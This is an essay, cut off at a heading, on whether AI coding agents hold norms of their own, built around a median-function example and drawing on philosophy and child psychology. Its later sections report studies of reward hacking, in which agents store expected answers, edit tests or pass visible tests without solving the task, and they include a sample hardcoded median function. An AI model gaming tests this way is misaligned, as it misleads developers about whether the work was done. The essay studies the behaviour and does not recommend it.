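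A coding agent seems to be a counterexample, since it may decline to delete a database when a user asks it to. The processor that runs it still can't refuse to do the next multiplication, but Haugeland's own answer to John Searle suggests that this doesn't matter. Searle imagined himself answering Chinese questions by following English instructions, and argued that a computer would understand Chinese no better than he did. Haugeland replied that nobody had expected the processor to understand Chinese, only the whole system. By the same reasoning, the whole agent might be able to refuse even though its processor can't. But it is still hard to say why the agent, when it refuses, is doing more than following a higher-priority rule it got from training.

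Haugeland connects responsibility with the possibility of being wrong about something. His essay "Truth and Rule-Following", which *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* quotes at length, explains this possibility with two kinds of skill. A person uses mundane skills to recognise and handle things, and constitutive skills to tell whether what she has found meets the standards for things of that kind. Suppose she takes a distant animal for a deer and, when she gets closer, for a cow. These findings conflict only if she also insists that deer don't turn into cows. If she does, her closer looks at the animal can together show that the first one was a mistake.

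An agent could similarly find the fault in the median function without any test from the developer. The first draft returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4] and −2 for [−1, −2, −3, −4]. If reversing the sign of every number must reverse the sign of the median, these results can't both be right. But the agent could also remove the conflict by dropping that requirement and describing the function as returning the higher of the two middle values, as `median_high` does. This is why Haugeland thinks commitment matters. Someone can use a standard to find an error only if they insist on it when a conflict first appears.

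Insisting on a standard forever would also be irresponsible. Discussing his paper "Authentic Intentionality" with Pagondiotis, Haugeland said that scientists need two kinds of responsibility. They have to care whether theory and observation agree, which he calls "giving a damn", and work to remove any conflict. If long effort fails, they also have to face the possibility of abandoning the theory. An agent that keeps repairing its code until the tests pass does something like the ordinary work of removing conflicts, but that doesn't show that it cares about the result. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, applies Haugeland's idea to language models and argues that understanding anything requires a capacity for taking responsibility.

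Haugeland was "quite confident" that computers can't take responsibility in this sense, but he doesn't prove it in the interview. Sarma claims to prove it for systems that work by optimisation.

### Sarma's argument from optimisation

Sarma distinguishes norms from rules such as "do not output X". A norm, for example that one shouldn't assert anything without enough evidence, also applies in situations that nobody listed beforehand. She thinks that a system needs two capacities to be responsive to norms:

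- **Incommensurability** is the capacity to treat some boundaries as limits that no gain can outweigh.
- **Apophatic responsiveness** is the capacity to suspend processing when an alarm signals that such a boundary is under threat, even if continuing has the highest expected value.

Sarma argues that the alarm can't depend on reasoning. Every physical system has limited bandwidth, energy and computing power, so its processing will sometimes fail. A monitor that had to reason to work out that something was wrong would rely on the same fallible processing, and so would a second monitor checking the first. The alarm therefore has to interrupt directly, as pain makes someone pull her hand off a hot stove before thinking.

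Sarma argues that optimisation rules out both capacities. Her main target is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on another model's predictions of people's preferences. This method has to combine all values into a single score, so if accuracy contributes 100 points, the system will sacrifice it for 101 points of user satisfaction. A prohibition never makes such a system stop, because it always picks the highest-scoring output and only moves to the next-best option. On her account, a trained refusal is just another weight in this calculation, which a clever prompt can outweigh, and a safety filter manages the system from outside.

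A verifier's score is also a single number, so the argument should extend to coding agents. A pass-or-fail reward contains only one value, but developers reintroduce trade-offs when they add a bonus for short or fast answers.

### Whether a trained model maximises anything when it runs

The argument holds only if maximising an objective determines everything the system does, including after training. Training adjusts a model's weights to raise an objective, the average score. Once the weights are frozen, the model only calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the surrounding software picks one. Suppose that, after a failed test, the model has a probability of 0.7 of editing the function, 0.2 of running another test and 0.1 of stopping to report that the test looks wrong. If the software samples from these probabilities, the agent will stop about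 one time in ten. It does not have to compare the rewards of the three actions to do so.

Sarma accepts that models often sample, but describes this as drawing a suboptimal token by chance. That description assumes that the probabilities rank outputs by reward, but they reflect everything that shaped the weights, including the text from which the model first learned to predict words. Also, software that always picks the most probable next token may not produce the most probable response. Suppose a response can begin with A, at a probability of 0.6, or with B, at 0.4, and the most probable continuation has a probability of 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. The software picks A, so its response has a probability of at most 0.30, while the most probable response beginning with B has a probability of 0.36.

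The running model could still be described as maximising some quantity, but so could almost any process. Sarma herself rejects this kind of description when others apply it to all human behaviour. She says it shows only that optimisation is a flexible way of describing things.

Her account of people raises a further problem for the premise. Natural selection favoured fitness, but she denies that people maximise it from moment to moment. Using a term from the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, she calls the mechanisms it produced "adaptation-executors", which work by their own logic without tracking fitness. Trained weights seem to fit this description too. Training favoured whatever raised the score, but the trained model doesn't calculate the score when it runs. If a brain shaped by selection can contain an alarm, the fact that training shaped a model's weights doesn't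 rule out their containing one.

A weaker version of the argument, that today's models happen to contain nothing that works as a firm boundary, could still be true. Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what it normally refuses to do, are some evidence for this. But Sarma says that people who fail to stop when they should can still have the capacity to stop, so a model's failures can't by themselves show that it lacks that capacity. She also leaves open whether a system that combines an optimiser with other components could qualify. A coding agent is such a system, because ordinary software controls which commands the model may run.

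Even if an agent had both capacities, it would be unclear whether the boundaries were its own. A release script that publishes a program only if every test passes has a limit that no gain can outweigh, and it halts when a test fails, but nobody would say it has norms of its own. Sarma would reply that the script follows a fixed rule and that a genuine alarm has to be part of the agent, not imposed on it. But then halting isn't enough, and we still need to know what makes a boundary the agent's own. Some norms also allow trade-offs. A programmer who needs the median of a billion prices might accept an approximation to save an hour and still regard it as less accurate by her own standard.

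### The test, the intention and the definition

"The designer's standard" can mean what her test requires, what she intends or the usual definition of what she is testing for, and these can differ. Suppose a developer is testing code that finds the median price in her shop. She copies an example from a statistics textbook, where the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2.5, but leaves out the decimal point. She also wants the result to be a price that some item in her shop has, so she would take the higher of the two middle prices. For the prices 1, 2, 3 and 4, the test as written requires 25, her intention requires 3 and the usual definition of a median requires 2.5.

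The ruler argument works best for the test as written. The test's number, 25, is in a file, where an agent can read it as the apprentice reads the slip, and anyone with access can replace it. Yet this standard hardly belongs to the developer, who would reject 25 as soon as she saw it. If an agent made its function return 25, it would pass the test, but nobody would want that result.

The agent has to infer the developer's intention from her request, the rest of the project and what she plans to do with the result, because it can't simply read that intention from a file. Comparing this with reading a ruler therefore understates what the agent does. But the claim that the standard belongs to someone else is strongest here, because the developer is usually the final authority on what she wants. If the agent returns 2.5 and she explains that she needs the price of a real item, the agent has failed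 to give her what she wanted, even though 2.5 is the median.

The definition of a median is a public convention, and anyone who insisted that the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4 was 25 would be wrong about medians. The people who trained the model didn't choose the definition, although they may have chosen to reward programs that meet it. So if "the designer's standard" means the public convention, it is misleading to say that it belongs to the designers, though that alone doesn't make it the agent's own.

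Haugeland's distinction between instituted and constituted standards helps to explain why. Greetings, his example of something merely instituted, are whatever a community treats as greetings, so the community can't be collectively wrong about what counts as one. Statisticians could likewise have defined the median of an even-length list as the higher of the two middle values instead of their average. But once they settled on the average, the median of a particular list was no longer up to them, and everyone who used a long list of prices could get its median wrong for years. An agent can therefore be wrong by a standard that nobody in the session controls, and so can the developer, who also learned the definition from other people.

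### What would make the standard the agent's own

Haugeland holds that following a rule requires being guided by it. Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, explains Haugeland's distinction between rules that describe behaviour and rules that govern it with a case from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective writes down everything he buys, and the two lists end up the same. But if the shopper's list says tea and he buys coffee, the mistake is in what he did, whereas if the detective writes "tea" when the man buys coffee, the mistake is in the detective's list. An agent that changes its function after a failed test treats the test as the shopper treats his list. If it changes the test to fit the function, it treats the test more like the detective's list. But being guided by a standard doesn't make it one's own, since the shopper might be running an errand for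 a neighbour who wrote the list.

A stronger sign would be that the agent keeps to the standard when nobody enforces it. Huemer (2020) argues in *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World* that following a rule takes commitment, resilience and a tendency to adjust one's behaviour to that of others who share the rule. Resilience seems to require some possibility of doing otherwise. *Did HAL Commit Murder?* points out that cheating was unthinkable for Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. We would hardly praise Deep Blue for its honesty. A coding agent can often edit its own tests, so leaving them alone may be better evidence of commitment. Suppose a developer tells the agent that she will neither run tests nor read the code, and it still averages the two middle values. Its adherence to the standard then doesn't depend on enforcement in that session. But the agent might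 only have a habit left over from training, and Huemer thinks that an outside observer can't establish whether someone is following a rule or merely behaving regularly.

Haugeland also asks for a readiness to revise or abandon the standard. An agent that compares the test with the definition and reports a missing decimal point has recognised that the test is wrong. It's harder to say what recognising an error in the definition would be. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* objects that, on Haugeland's account, the standards that define a domain can turn out to be unworkable but never mistaken. His account implies that if everything we had called a cat turned out to be a robot, there were never any cats, whereas it seems better to say that we had been wrong about cats. The paper grants that his account is more plausible for games such as chess. The median is more like chess than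 like a cat, so someone who switches to the higher middle value has changed the definition rather than corrected it.

An agent could recognise that the median is the wrong thing to calculate. For the prices 1, 1, 100 and 100, the median is 50.5, which is far from the price of any item. An agent that pointed this out and suggested reporting two groups of prices would be questioning the standard it had been given. This comes closer to what Haugeland asks for, although the agent would be doing it to tell the developer what they wanted to know.

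Toribio's own proposal concerns responsibility for mistakes. If an optical illusion makes someone see ten steps instead of twelve and she falls, she has misrepresented the stairs, but nobody would hold her responsible. Toribio contrasts her with Joe, a trained logician. Joe knows that London is larger than Paris and has just learned that Paris is larger than St. Louis, yet he says that St. Louis is larger than London. Joe should have done better, because we can ask him for his reasons and he can see for himself where they fail, even if the mistake never affects anything he does.

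If a developer asks a coding agent why its function returned 3, it can reply, as Joe might, that it forgot about lists of even length. But Sarma points out that a model produces its explanations by the same process as its conclusions, so an explanation may justify a result without having led to it. Answering for a mistake can also involve putting it right. The developer will have to apologise and repay the money if the wrong median leads her to overcharge a customer. Sarma accordingly assigns all responsibility for an AI system's mistakes to the people who design, deploy and operate it. But an employer may also have to pay for an employee's miscalculation, so who pays doesn't settle whose mistake it was. The employee can at least remember the mistake and check more carefully next time, which an agent with fixed weights can't do without a record of the session.

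## Human norms are inherited too

People get nearly all their standards from parents, teachers and institutions, including the standards they care about most. The carpenter who wrote down the lengths for his apprentice learned the centimetre at school, just as the developer learned the definition of a median from a teacher or a textbook. If a standard from outside could never become someone's own, hardly anyone would have norms of their own. We don't accept that conclusion about people, so we can't conclude that an agent's norms belong to its designers just because the designers supplied them.

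This objection removes one argument against agents having norms of their own, but it doesn't show that they have them. A parrot that says "please" also learned to do so from people, and it doesn't follow that the parrot has a norm of politeness. Anyone who wants to separate people from coding agents has to say what people do with an inherited standard that agents don't. Haugeland answered that people commit themselves to the standard and may revise it. Psychologists have studied this question using children's games, because children learn the rules from other people and usually little depends on those rules outside the game.

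### What children do with a rule they were taught

For *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget asked some twenty boys between four and thirteen to teach him marbles. He also asked whether they could invent a new rule, and whether it would be a real one. The youngest boys each played in their own way, even when they thought they were playing together. From about seven they tried to win and kept to common rules within a game, and by eleven or twelve they knew the rules in great detail.

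Until nine or ten, boys tended to say that the rules came from fathers or other elders and that nobody could change them, although the younger ones constantly broke them. Older boys thought the players could change a rule if they all agreed. Piaget concluded that children first obey rules out of respect for adults and later make them their own by playing with equals. Both groups had inherited the rules, so on his account owning a rule depends on one's standing among the players, not on where the rule came from.

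Later experiments found signs that much younger children grasp rules. *The Sources of Normativity* (Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello, 2008) reports two studies with children aged two and three. An experimenter showed each child a simple game and played it with them. Then a second experimenter's puppet asked to join in and made a mistake. In a control condition, the puppet made the same movement in a context where it wasn't a mistake.

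According to the summary in *Young children's creation and transmission of social norms*, three-year-olds, and to some extent two-year-olds, used normative language to protest against the mistakes, saying things like "No! It does not go like this!" The control condition matters because a child might protest simply because they dislike a movement. A child who objects to it mainly when it breaks a rule seems to be applying the rule to someone else.

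According to *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, children by age five make up their own norms in new games they play together. They also protest violations that would benefit them in a competitive game. A coding agent would do something similar if it pointed out that a test had wrongly accepted its faulty median function.

Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, ask what children's protests in the puppet experiments can tell us about their early understanding of norms. They describe the broken rules as constitutive, meaning that the rules define the game. Someone who moves a chess bishop like a knight has stopped playing chess, and someone who returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 hasn't calculated the usual median. A child could correct such a mistake because she knows what the game is, without thinking that players owe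 it to one another to follow the rules.

### Whether general learning is enough

Children might protest so early because they are born prepared for norms, or because they learn about them quickly. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes defends a mostly learned account in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023). Monsó and Moore (2023), in *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, divide her account into compliance (acting in ways that win approval), enforcement (reacting positively or negatively to what others do) and commentary (using normative language to judge what is appropriate). Compliance and enforcement depend on inherited processes that humans share with many other animals and use for many other purposes. Commentary requires explicit thought about norms, which Heyes believes people acquire from their culture.

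On this account, a child who protests against the puppet may be unpleasantly surprised. She predicted the movement she knew, saw a different one, and now expects to miss the approval or warm feeling that usually follows. Between 18 and 36 months, some children have also learned through reinforcement that saying "No!", "Stop!" or "must", which Heyes calls "pushy words", tends to change what other people do. The protest would then be a reaction to a failed prediction, without any thought about how one ought to play.

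The control condition used by Rakoczy and colleagues doesn't refute this, because children may also expect a different movement in a different context. Heyes suggests making the correct and incorrect actions equally familiar, which would help to show whether children object to the surprise or to the broken rule. When children object to a violation in their own favour, a missed reward is a less convincing explanation, although they may care more about approval than about winning.

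*Young children enforce social norms* instead attributes enforcement to children's growing identification with their cultural group, and argues that individual motives don't easily explain it. Some expectations about norms appear before children can talk. In *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, Köster and Hepach (2024) measured the pupils of 11-month-olds. The infants showed surprise when a group disapproved of and excluded someone who had behaved like everyone else, or approved of and included someone who had behaved differently. This fits an inborn readiness for norms, but the infants could also have learned these expectations in their first eleven months.

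Even the explicit part may not need a dedicated psychological mechanism. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, her reply to critics, Heyes grants that the philosopher Kim Sterelny may be right to suspect that people think about norms as they think about other subjects. If he is, a general reasoner would need only the right subject matter. But similar behaviour can come from different processes. Vogel and Lockwood (2023), in *Normative Processing Needs Multiple Levels of Explanation*, cite evidence that social and non-social learning can differ, both in their computations and in the brain.

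In *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*, Gonzalez-Cabrera (2022) thinks that human norms arose when the ability to reason about means and ends, which great apes also have, evolved together with a more recent capacity for sharing goals. He describes how a person represents a norm along three dimensions: how widely it applies, how far she keeps it for its own sake, and how little she tolerates violations. He suggests that people could learn a norm's position on these dimensions by policy-gradient reinforcement learning, which developers also use to train coding agents.

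If he is right, this kind of training doesn't by itself prevent an agent from having norms. But a child notices and wants the approval that rewards her, whereas a model doesn't ordinarily read the verifier's score. Whether norm psychology is innate or learned matters less in deciding if a learner's norms are its own, since a child chooses neither her genes nor her upbringing.

### Norms that need other people

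The older boys Piaget studied could change the rules of marbles only together. Many philosophers think that even following a rule takes more than one person. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to add 2. The pupil writes 996, 998, 1000 and then 1004, 1008, and believes he is going on in the same way. His earlier answers don't show that he is wrong, because they also fit the rule "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that". If he were the only judge, whatever seemed right to him would be right. On the reading that Kripke made famous, only a practice in which people can correct one another makes following a rule different from merely thinking that one is following it.

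An agent that has the wrong definition of a median and passes its own test is in the same position as the pupil. Its code and its test agree, so it needs someone else, or a textbook that someone else wrote, to supply the usual definition. An agent can discover some errors without other people's help, such as a false assumption about where a file is. But the pupil can't learn from events in the world that he should have written 1002, unless he was counting something.

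This argument could also undermine the norms that enactivists find in bacteria. De Pinedo García (2020), in *Ecological Psychology and Enactivism*, reports the objection that such norms are private rule-following, since an organism may need social correction to learn the difference between being correct and only seeming so. He used to deny that norms apply to non-social animals and plants, but now thinks they do. Saying that a pond is a better environment for a frog is an evaluation, which differs from saying that the pond contains more of some protein, even if the protein is what makes it better. He thinks that recognising something as an agent already commits us to views about what it should do. If so, examining a coding agent's mechanism could never completely settle whether it has norms, because part of the question is how we ought to treat it.

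In "From Autonomy to Heteronomy (and Back)" (2009), Pierre Steiner and John Stewart argue from within the enactive tradition that individuals don't generate social norms. These norms exist before a person encounters them, and they make activities such as voting and getting married possible. This raises a related problem for Barandiaran and Almendros's argument that ChatGPT has no norms of its own partly because its training objective comes from outside. By the same standard, nobody's norms about voting are their own. An enactivist can reply that a voter also has a body with needs, which gives her something at stake in society, while a language model has nothing comparable. But this reply relies on the model's lack of a stake, and the outside origin of its objective adds little.

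In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the philosopher Robert Brandom describes in more detail what people do for one another in such a practice. On his account, someone who asserts something undertakes a commitment, and others can ask what entitles her to it. Suppose a programmer tells a colleague that her median function works for every list of numbers. That commits her to its working for lists of even length, whether or not she has thought of them. If the colleague finds that it returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, she has to withdraw the claim or defend it, for example by explaining that she meant the higher median. He may also trust her next claim less. Brandom calls this mutual tracking of commitments and entitlements "scorekeeping".

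On this view, the programmer's norm isn't independent of everyone who might apply it, though a norm of one's own is supposed to be. It is independent of any particular observer, since her colleague could also be wrong about medians and she could correct him. The norm is hers because she is one of the people who apply it to one another, whereas a measuring ruler is subject to people's standards but never holds anyone to them.

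*Norm Participation Grounds Language* (Schlangen, 2022) uses this idea to distinguish norm conformance from norm participation. A program that has learned to label pictures of tigers "tiger" conforms to a norm if its labels are usually right. A participant can also give the norm as a reason and respond to two kinds of challenge. Someone might say that the animal is a leopard, because it has spots, or might question the norm itself by asking, "Says who?" In 1893, the US Supreme Court settled a dispute of the second kind when it ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes, although they are biologically fruit.

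Such negotiation is a routine part of conversation. Schlangen cites a study across languages that found that people try to repair a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes. It also begins early. In another study he cites, about half of the attempts to communicate by children between twelve and eighteen months old led to some repair. Adults treat the child as trying to say something and show her how to say it.

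Schlangen wrote that the language systems of 2022 could only conform to norms. But he thought a system would get somewhat closer to meaningful language if it kept a coherent set of norms, explained itself in terms of them and reacted to corrections. Coding agents now do some of this. If a developer objects to a median of 2.5 because no item in the shop has that price, an agent can explain the usual definition and then use `median_high` for the rest of the session. Schlangen calls such local agreements about how to talk "conceptual pacts". He also says that a system can't take responsibility for its commitments because it cannot "suffer the consequences", so the organisation that deploys it must take responsibility instead.

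### Whether behaviour could show that a model takes part

According to Enzo Fenoglio's *Asymmetric Communication*, when people and language models communicate, only the human receiver enforces correctness, only people are accountable, and an output has standing only if people take it up. On this view, an agent can produce a wrong median, but the mistake isn't the agent's, because the agent never committed itself to anything. A more capable model wouldn't change this, but it would make it easier for people to forget.

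According to Fenoglio, no behaviour could show that the model had become a participant, because participation is a position among others and not an ability. Refereeing is similar. A spectator may know the rules of football better than the referee and call every offside correctly, but she can't disallow a goal. Studying her eyesight or knowledge wouldn't reveal whether she was the referee. Similarly, Fenoglio grants that models can to some extent monitor and report their own internal states, but denies that this amounts to undertaking a commitment.

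We can identify the referee by watching whether the players stop when she whistles. For evidence that a coding agent has similar authority, we could check whether a team lets the agent's review block a colleague's code, and whether the colleague has to answer its objections. Fenoglio would presumably reply that people gave the agent this power and remain answerable for how it uses it. He leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems a normative position, but he denies that a machine could acquire one on its own.

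A child can't do that either. Adults correct her first words as failed attempts long before she can defend a claim, and they gradually let her make promises, referee games and sign contracts, largely based on how she behaves. So even if behaviour doesn't make someone a participant, it can be a good reason to treat them as one, and it is unclear why this should never be true of a machine. Fenoglio's position is more convincing as a description of who answers for an agent's code today than as a limit on what its behaviour could ever justify.

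Researchers have observed conventions emerging among interacting language models, but Fenoglio counts these as stable patterns that become norms only when people take them up. Surprisingly, his account implies that if one agent rejected another's median function and the second agent fixed it, the exchange would have no communicative standing unless a person eventually read or used the result. People's norms don't need outside approval of this kind. A defender of his account has to explain why a community of people can sustain its own norms and a community of agents can't, and the present roles of people and agents aren't enough to explain it.

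### People as pattern completers

The accounts of mutual accountability start from what people do and conclude that models fall short of it. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, instead use a language model to explain people. They assume that a person's brain contains something like a language model that has already absorbed her culture. She acts by completing a pattern, as if she had asked herself how someone like her would behave in her circumstances.

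In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, so the most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana. Nothing in the model calculates a reward. Weighing options by their expected value is just another practice people have learned to find appropriate in some situations, such as economics.

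Leibo and colleagues define norms in terms of conventions and sanctions. A behaviour is conventional if people reproduce it because of precedent. To test this, we can imagine replacing a fraction *f* of someone's relevant memories with memories of a different behaviour. If she is sensitive to convention, that behaviour becomes more probable as *f* grows. A sanction is information from other people, such as a frown or a piece of gossip, that reverses which of two actions is more likely. A behaviour is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning supports it among people who are mostly strangers.

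A coding agent seems to fit much of this theory. If most files in a project use `median_high`, the agent will probably use it too, and a reviewer's comment that "we average the middle values here" can reverse its choice. A failed test that a developer wrote might count as a sanction, but a missing-file message wouldn't, because it doesn't come from other people's approval or disapproval. The theory also distinguishes explicit norms, which people recall and apply in a particular context, from implicit norms, which repetition has built into the network's weights. In a coding agent, in-context feedback works much like the first kind and training much like the second.

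If people follow norms in this way, "it only completes patterns" isn't a reason to deny that an agent follows norms. But the support for the theory is mostly indirect. Leibo and colleagues argue that it needs fewer assumptions than rational choice theories to explain the same facts, but the language model it relies on is itself a very large assumption. Because a language model has learned from an enormous record of human behaviour, we would expect it to reproduce that behaviour even if people work in some other way. The theory also starts with adults who already know their culture and doesn't explain much about how children learn it.

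Hadza bow makers in Tanzania are experts whose bows provide most of the meat in their people's diet. In a 2021 study that Leibo and colleagues discuss, the bow makers didn't know about some of the trade-offs in bow design, and most participants justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way" or by referring to their elders. It would be strange to conclude that the standards of bow making weren't their own. So owning a standard can't require being able to justify or revise it, unless an appeal to tradition counts as a justification. An agent that defends the value 2.5 by citing a textbook gives the same kind of reason.

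### A child, an apprentice and a coding agent

These accounts suggest four things to compare in learners who have all inherited their standards. The apprentice here is the carpenter's.

| | Child learning a game | Apprentice | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | Objects to a puppet's mistake by about three | Tells a colleague that a plank is too short | Can object to faulty code in a review |
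| Teaching others | Can show a newcomer how to play | May later train apprentices | Explains medians and writes documentation |
| Changing the rule | Makes up norms in new games by five | Can help to change a workshop's practice once others accept him | Can propose a change, which the developer accepts or rejects |
| Bearing consequences | Others may refuse to play with her | May lose pay or his job | Users may switch to another agent, and people answer for its errors |

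Teaching does the least to distinguish an agent from a tool that has no norms. A textbook also teaches the definition of a median, and nobody thinks the book has norms. An agent can do more, since it can find out what a particular learner has misunderstood, but this is mainly a difference in skill.

Protest would be better evidence if researchers tested it as Rakoczy and colleagues did. An agent could work in two projects where a colleague submits the same median function, which returns the higher of the two middle values. One project's documentation requires their average, and the other's requires the higher value. If the agent objected only in the project that requires the average, without being asked to review the function, its behavior would match the children's basic result. A critic could attribute the objection to training that rewarded agents for pointing out problems, but Heyes explains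 the children's protests in much the same way. Agents that question a faulty test would provide related evidence.

People and agents differ partly in who has a say in changing the rules. No single person can change the definition of a median either, but Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a whole group adopted a minority's convention once the minority grew beyond about 25%. An agent's choices could add to the precedents that others follow, especially if many developers use the same model, so it might help change a convention without being given a say. That influence would still be less than the agreement among equals that Piaget's older boys had in mind.

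Humans and AI agents differ most in the consequences they face for breaking norms, but it is doubtful that having norms requires such consequences. A three-year-old can't pay for a window she breaks, so her parents have to answer for it. She can still lose her place in the game if the other children leave her out. A team could give a coding agent a lasting record of its work and take away its right to approve code after it gets several medians wrong. The agent would then have a position that others could withdraw, but losing it would matter to the agent only if it needed or cared about the position.

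## When an agent can pass the tests without doing the task

Suppose a project tests its `median` function on only two lists, [5, 1, 3] and [1, 2, 3, 4]. An agent could pass both tests by special-casing, with the two answers stored in the function:

```
def median(xs):
    answers = {(5, 1, 3): 3, (1, 2, 3, 4): 2.5}
    return answers[tuple(xs)]
```

This function stops with an error on any other list. A real median function also passes both tests, but we can't tell from that whether the agent was following the definition of a median or only the tests. We can learn more about which standard an agent follows from programs like the one with stored answers, which passes the tests without doing the task, than from correct programs.

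The same problem arises outside programming. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game-playing agent whose trainers rewarded it for collecting a coin. The agent had learned to run to the right, but this looked correct as long as running right led to the coin.

None of the four positions clearly makes the stored answers an error for the agent itself, though this is an inference from them. The agent has nothing at stake, training may have preserved special-casing because it passes the tests, and the function may fail only the developer's standard. On Bickhard's account, the agent correctly anticipated that the tests would pass, so it has no false anticipation to discover.

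### Contest problems with editable tests

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) measured how often agents take such shortcuts when doing so is easy. They call this reward hacking, the usual term for getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. They gave each agent 154 hard programming-contest problems and ten minutes for each. The agent worked in a folder containing the problem, a template for the solution, a file of test cases and the script that ran them, all of which it could edit.

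The researchers looked for cheating in three ways. They kept back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, as held-out tests. They checked whether the agent had changed or deleted the test files, and they had language models judge the submitted code. For three commercial agents, a person then reviewed the flagged cases:

| | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
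| Stored answers, 145 clear problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changed the tests, 145 clear problems | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Partial solution, 145 clear problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Stored answers, 9 ambiguous problems | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |

A partial solution passes many of the given tests without solving the problem, for example by returning 0 for every large input because 0 is usually right. Gabor and colleagues consider this undesirable but don't count it as reward hacking, since it could be an agent's best effort at a problem it can't solve.

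In the ambiguous problems, the tests accepted only one of several correct outputs or included cases that broke the problem's rules. For example, a problem might say that either middle value is acceptable as the median, while its test accepts only the higher one. An agent that returns 2 for [1, 2, 3, 4] would then fail despite doing what the problem asks. On some of the real problems, the accepted output was so arbitrary that an agent could hardly pass without storing answers or changing the tests. Each of the nine problems changes a rate by 11 points, so the exact figures mean little, but the difference from the clear problems is too large to ignore.

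Claude Code's behaviour on the clear problems is more puzzling. When it stored answers in a program, it stored only a few, and some of these programs failed even the visible tests. In many of these cases, it then tried to write a real solution. If its only aim had been to pass the tests, copying the remaining answers from the file would have been easier. This is weak evidence that the task itself influenced what the agent did, although training might just have made honest attempts more likely than thorough cheating.

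Gabor and colleagues suggest that Claude Code may have cheated more than Gemini because it made many small edits, which gave it frequent reminders that the tests were failing and more opportunities to cheat. This complicates the view that an agent has norms because it acts on feedback. The same failure message can lead an agent to repair the program or to find a way around the test, and Bickhard's mechanism does not determine which it will do.

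The researchers also tested more models with one common set of tools and found no clear trend in cheating over time across all models. Anthropic's later reasoning models cheated less than its earlier ones, but this may be because the problems stayed the same and the later models could solve more of them. They might still cheat on harder problems.

Held-out tests don't always show whether an agent has solved a problem. Three of Claude Code's partial solutions passed them all because the test cases covered the problem badly, while a few honest programs failed one because they were slow or missed an unusual case. GPT-5 was a better judge. On the clear problems, it wrongly flagged one program and caught every case the researchers knew of, though they had confirmed only 12.

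### Programs that pass one feature at a time

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, studied larger programs. Their 30 tasks range from a parser for a common data format, with about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version, to an operating-system kernel with about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features. The instructions require these combinations, so the held-out tests add no new demands. For each program, the researchers calculated the gap between the two pass rates:

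Δ = s(visible) − s(held-out)

The median function with stored answers would pass all of its visible tests and fail any held-out test on a new list, so its gap would be 100 percentage points. A function that computes medians correctly would have a gap of zero.

Zhao and colleagues tested Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode with several other models. Scores on the visible tests were close to perfect in most settings, but scores on the held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code's average gap between the two was 43 to 48 points, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. The 90th-percentile gap across runs rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length was only a rough predictor. More capable models had smaller gaps, and letting agents work for more steps didn't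 reliably close them.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and held-out test scores reward hacking, but most of it wasn't cheating in the ordinary sense. One agent wrote a database program that passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. The program could join two tables and group rows, but its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join. The researchers say this wasn't deliberate, and they found that deliberate exploits were rare. A student who can do every exercise in a chapter may still fail an exam that combines them, and we wouldn't conclude that she cared only about the exercises.

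Adding visible tests of combined features also had mixed effects. It reduced the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agents could build the right program once the tests drew attention to it. On a task that required a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions), the gap grew by 25 points.

A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 built under continuous human supervision also passed more of the visible tests (97.8%) than of the held-out ones (83.3%), mainly because it accepted faulty programs it should have rejected. Its developers had worked from tests that contained only valid programs. Incomplete tests can therefore produce a gap even when people are supervising and nobody is trying to cheat.

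On Bickhard's account, the database program and the stored medians differ in a way that the gap doesn't show. The agent that wrote the database program may well have anticipated that joining and grouping would work together. If so, its anticipation was false, and it could have discovered this by running one combined query. An agent that knowingly stored two medians wouldn't have anticipated a correct answer for a third list, so it would learn nothing new from failing there. Having the agent write down a prediction before the test would help to tell these cases apart.

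One of the rare exploits also shows how hard it can be to say which system has the norm. Codex was working on the C compiler under a search program that keeps several versions and continues from promising ones. An early version was a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. In a later version, Codex stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. That version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and the search program selected it.

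Codex wrote both compilers, but the search program chose between them using a score that people had specified. This fits the view that the standard, at least for this choice, belonged to the designers. On the selected-function account, the table survived because it passed tests, so passing tests might be its function. But the search did not change the model's weights, so this selection gave the agent itself no new function.

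### Shortcuts that the instructions forbid

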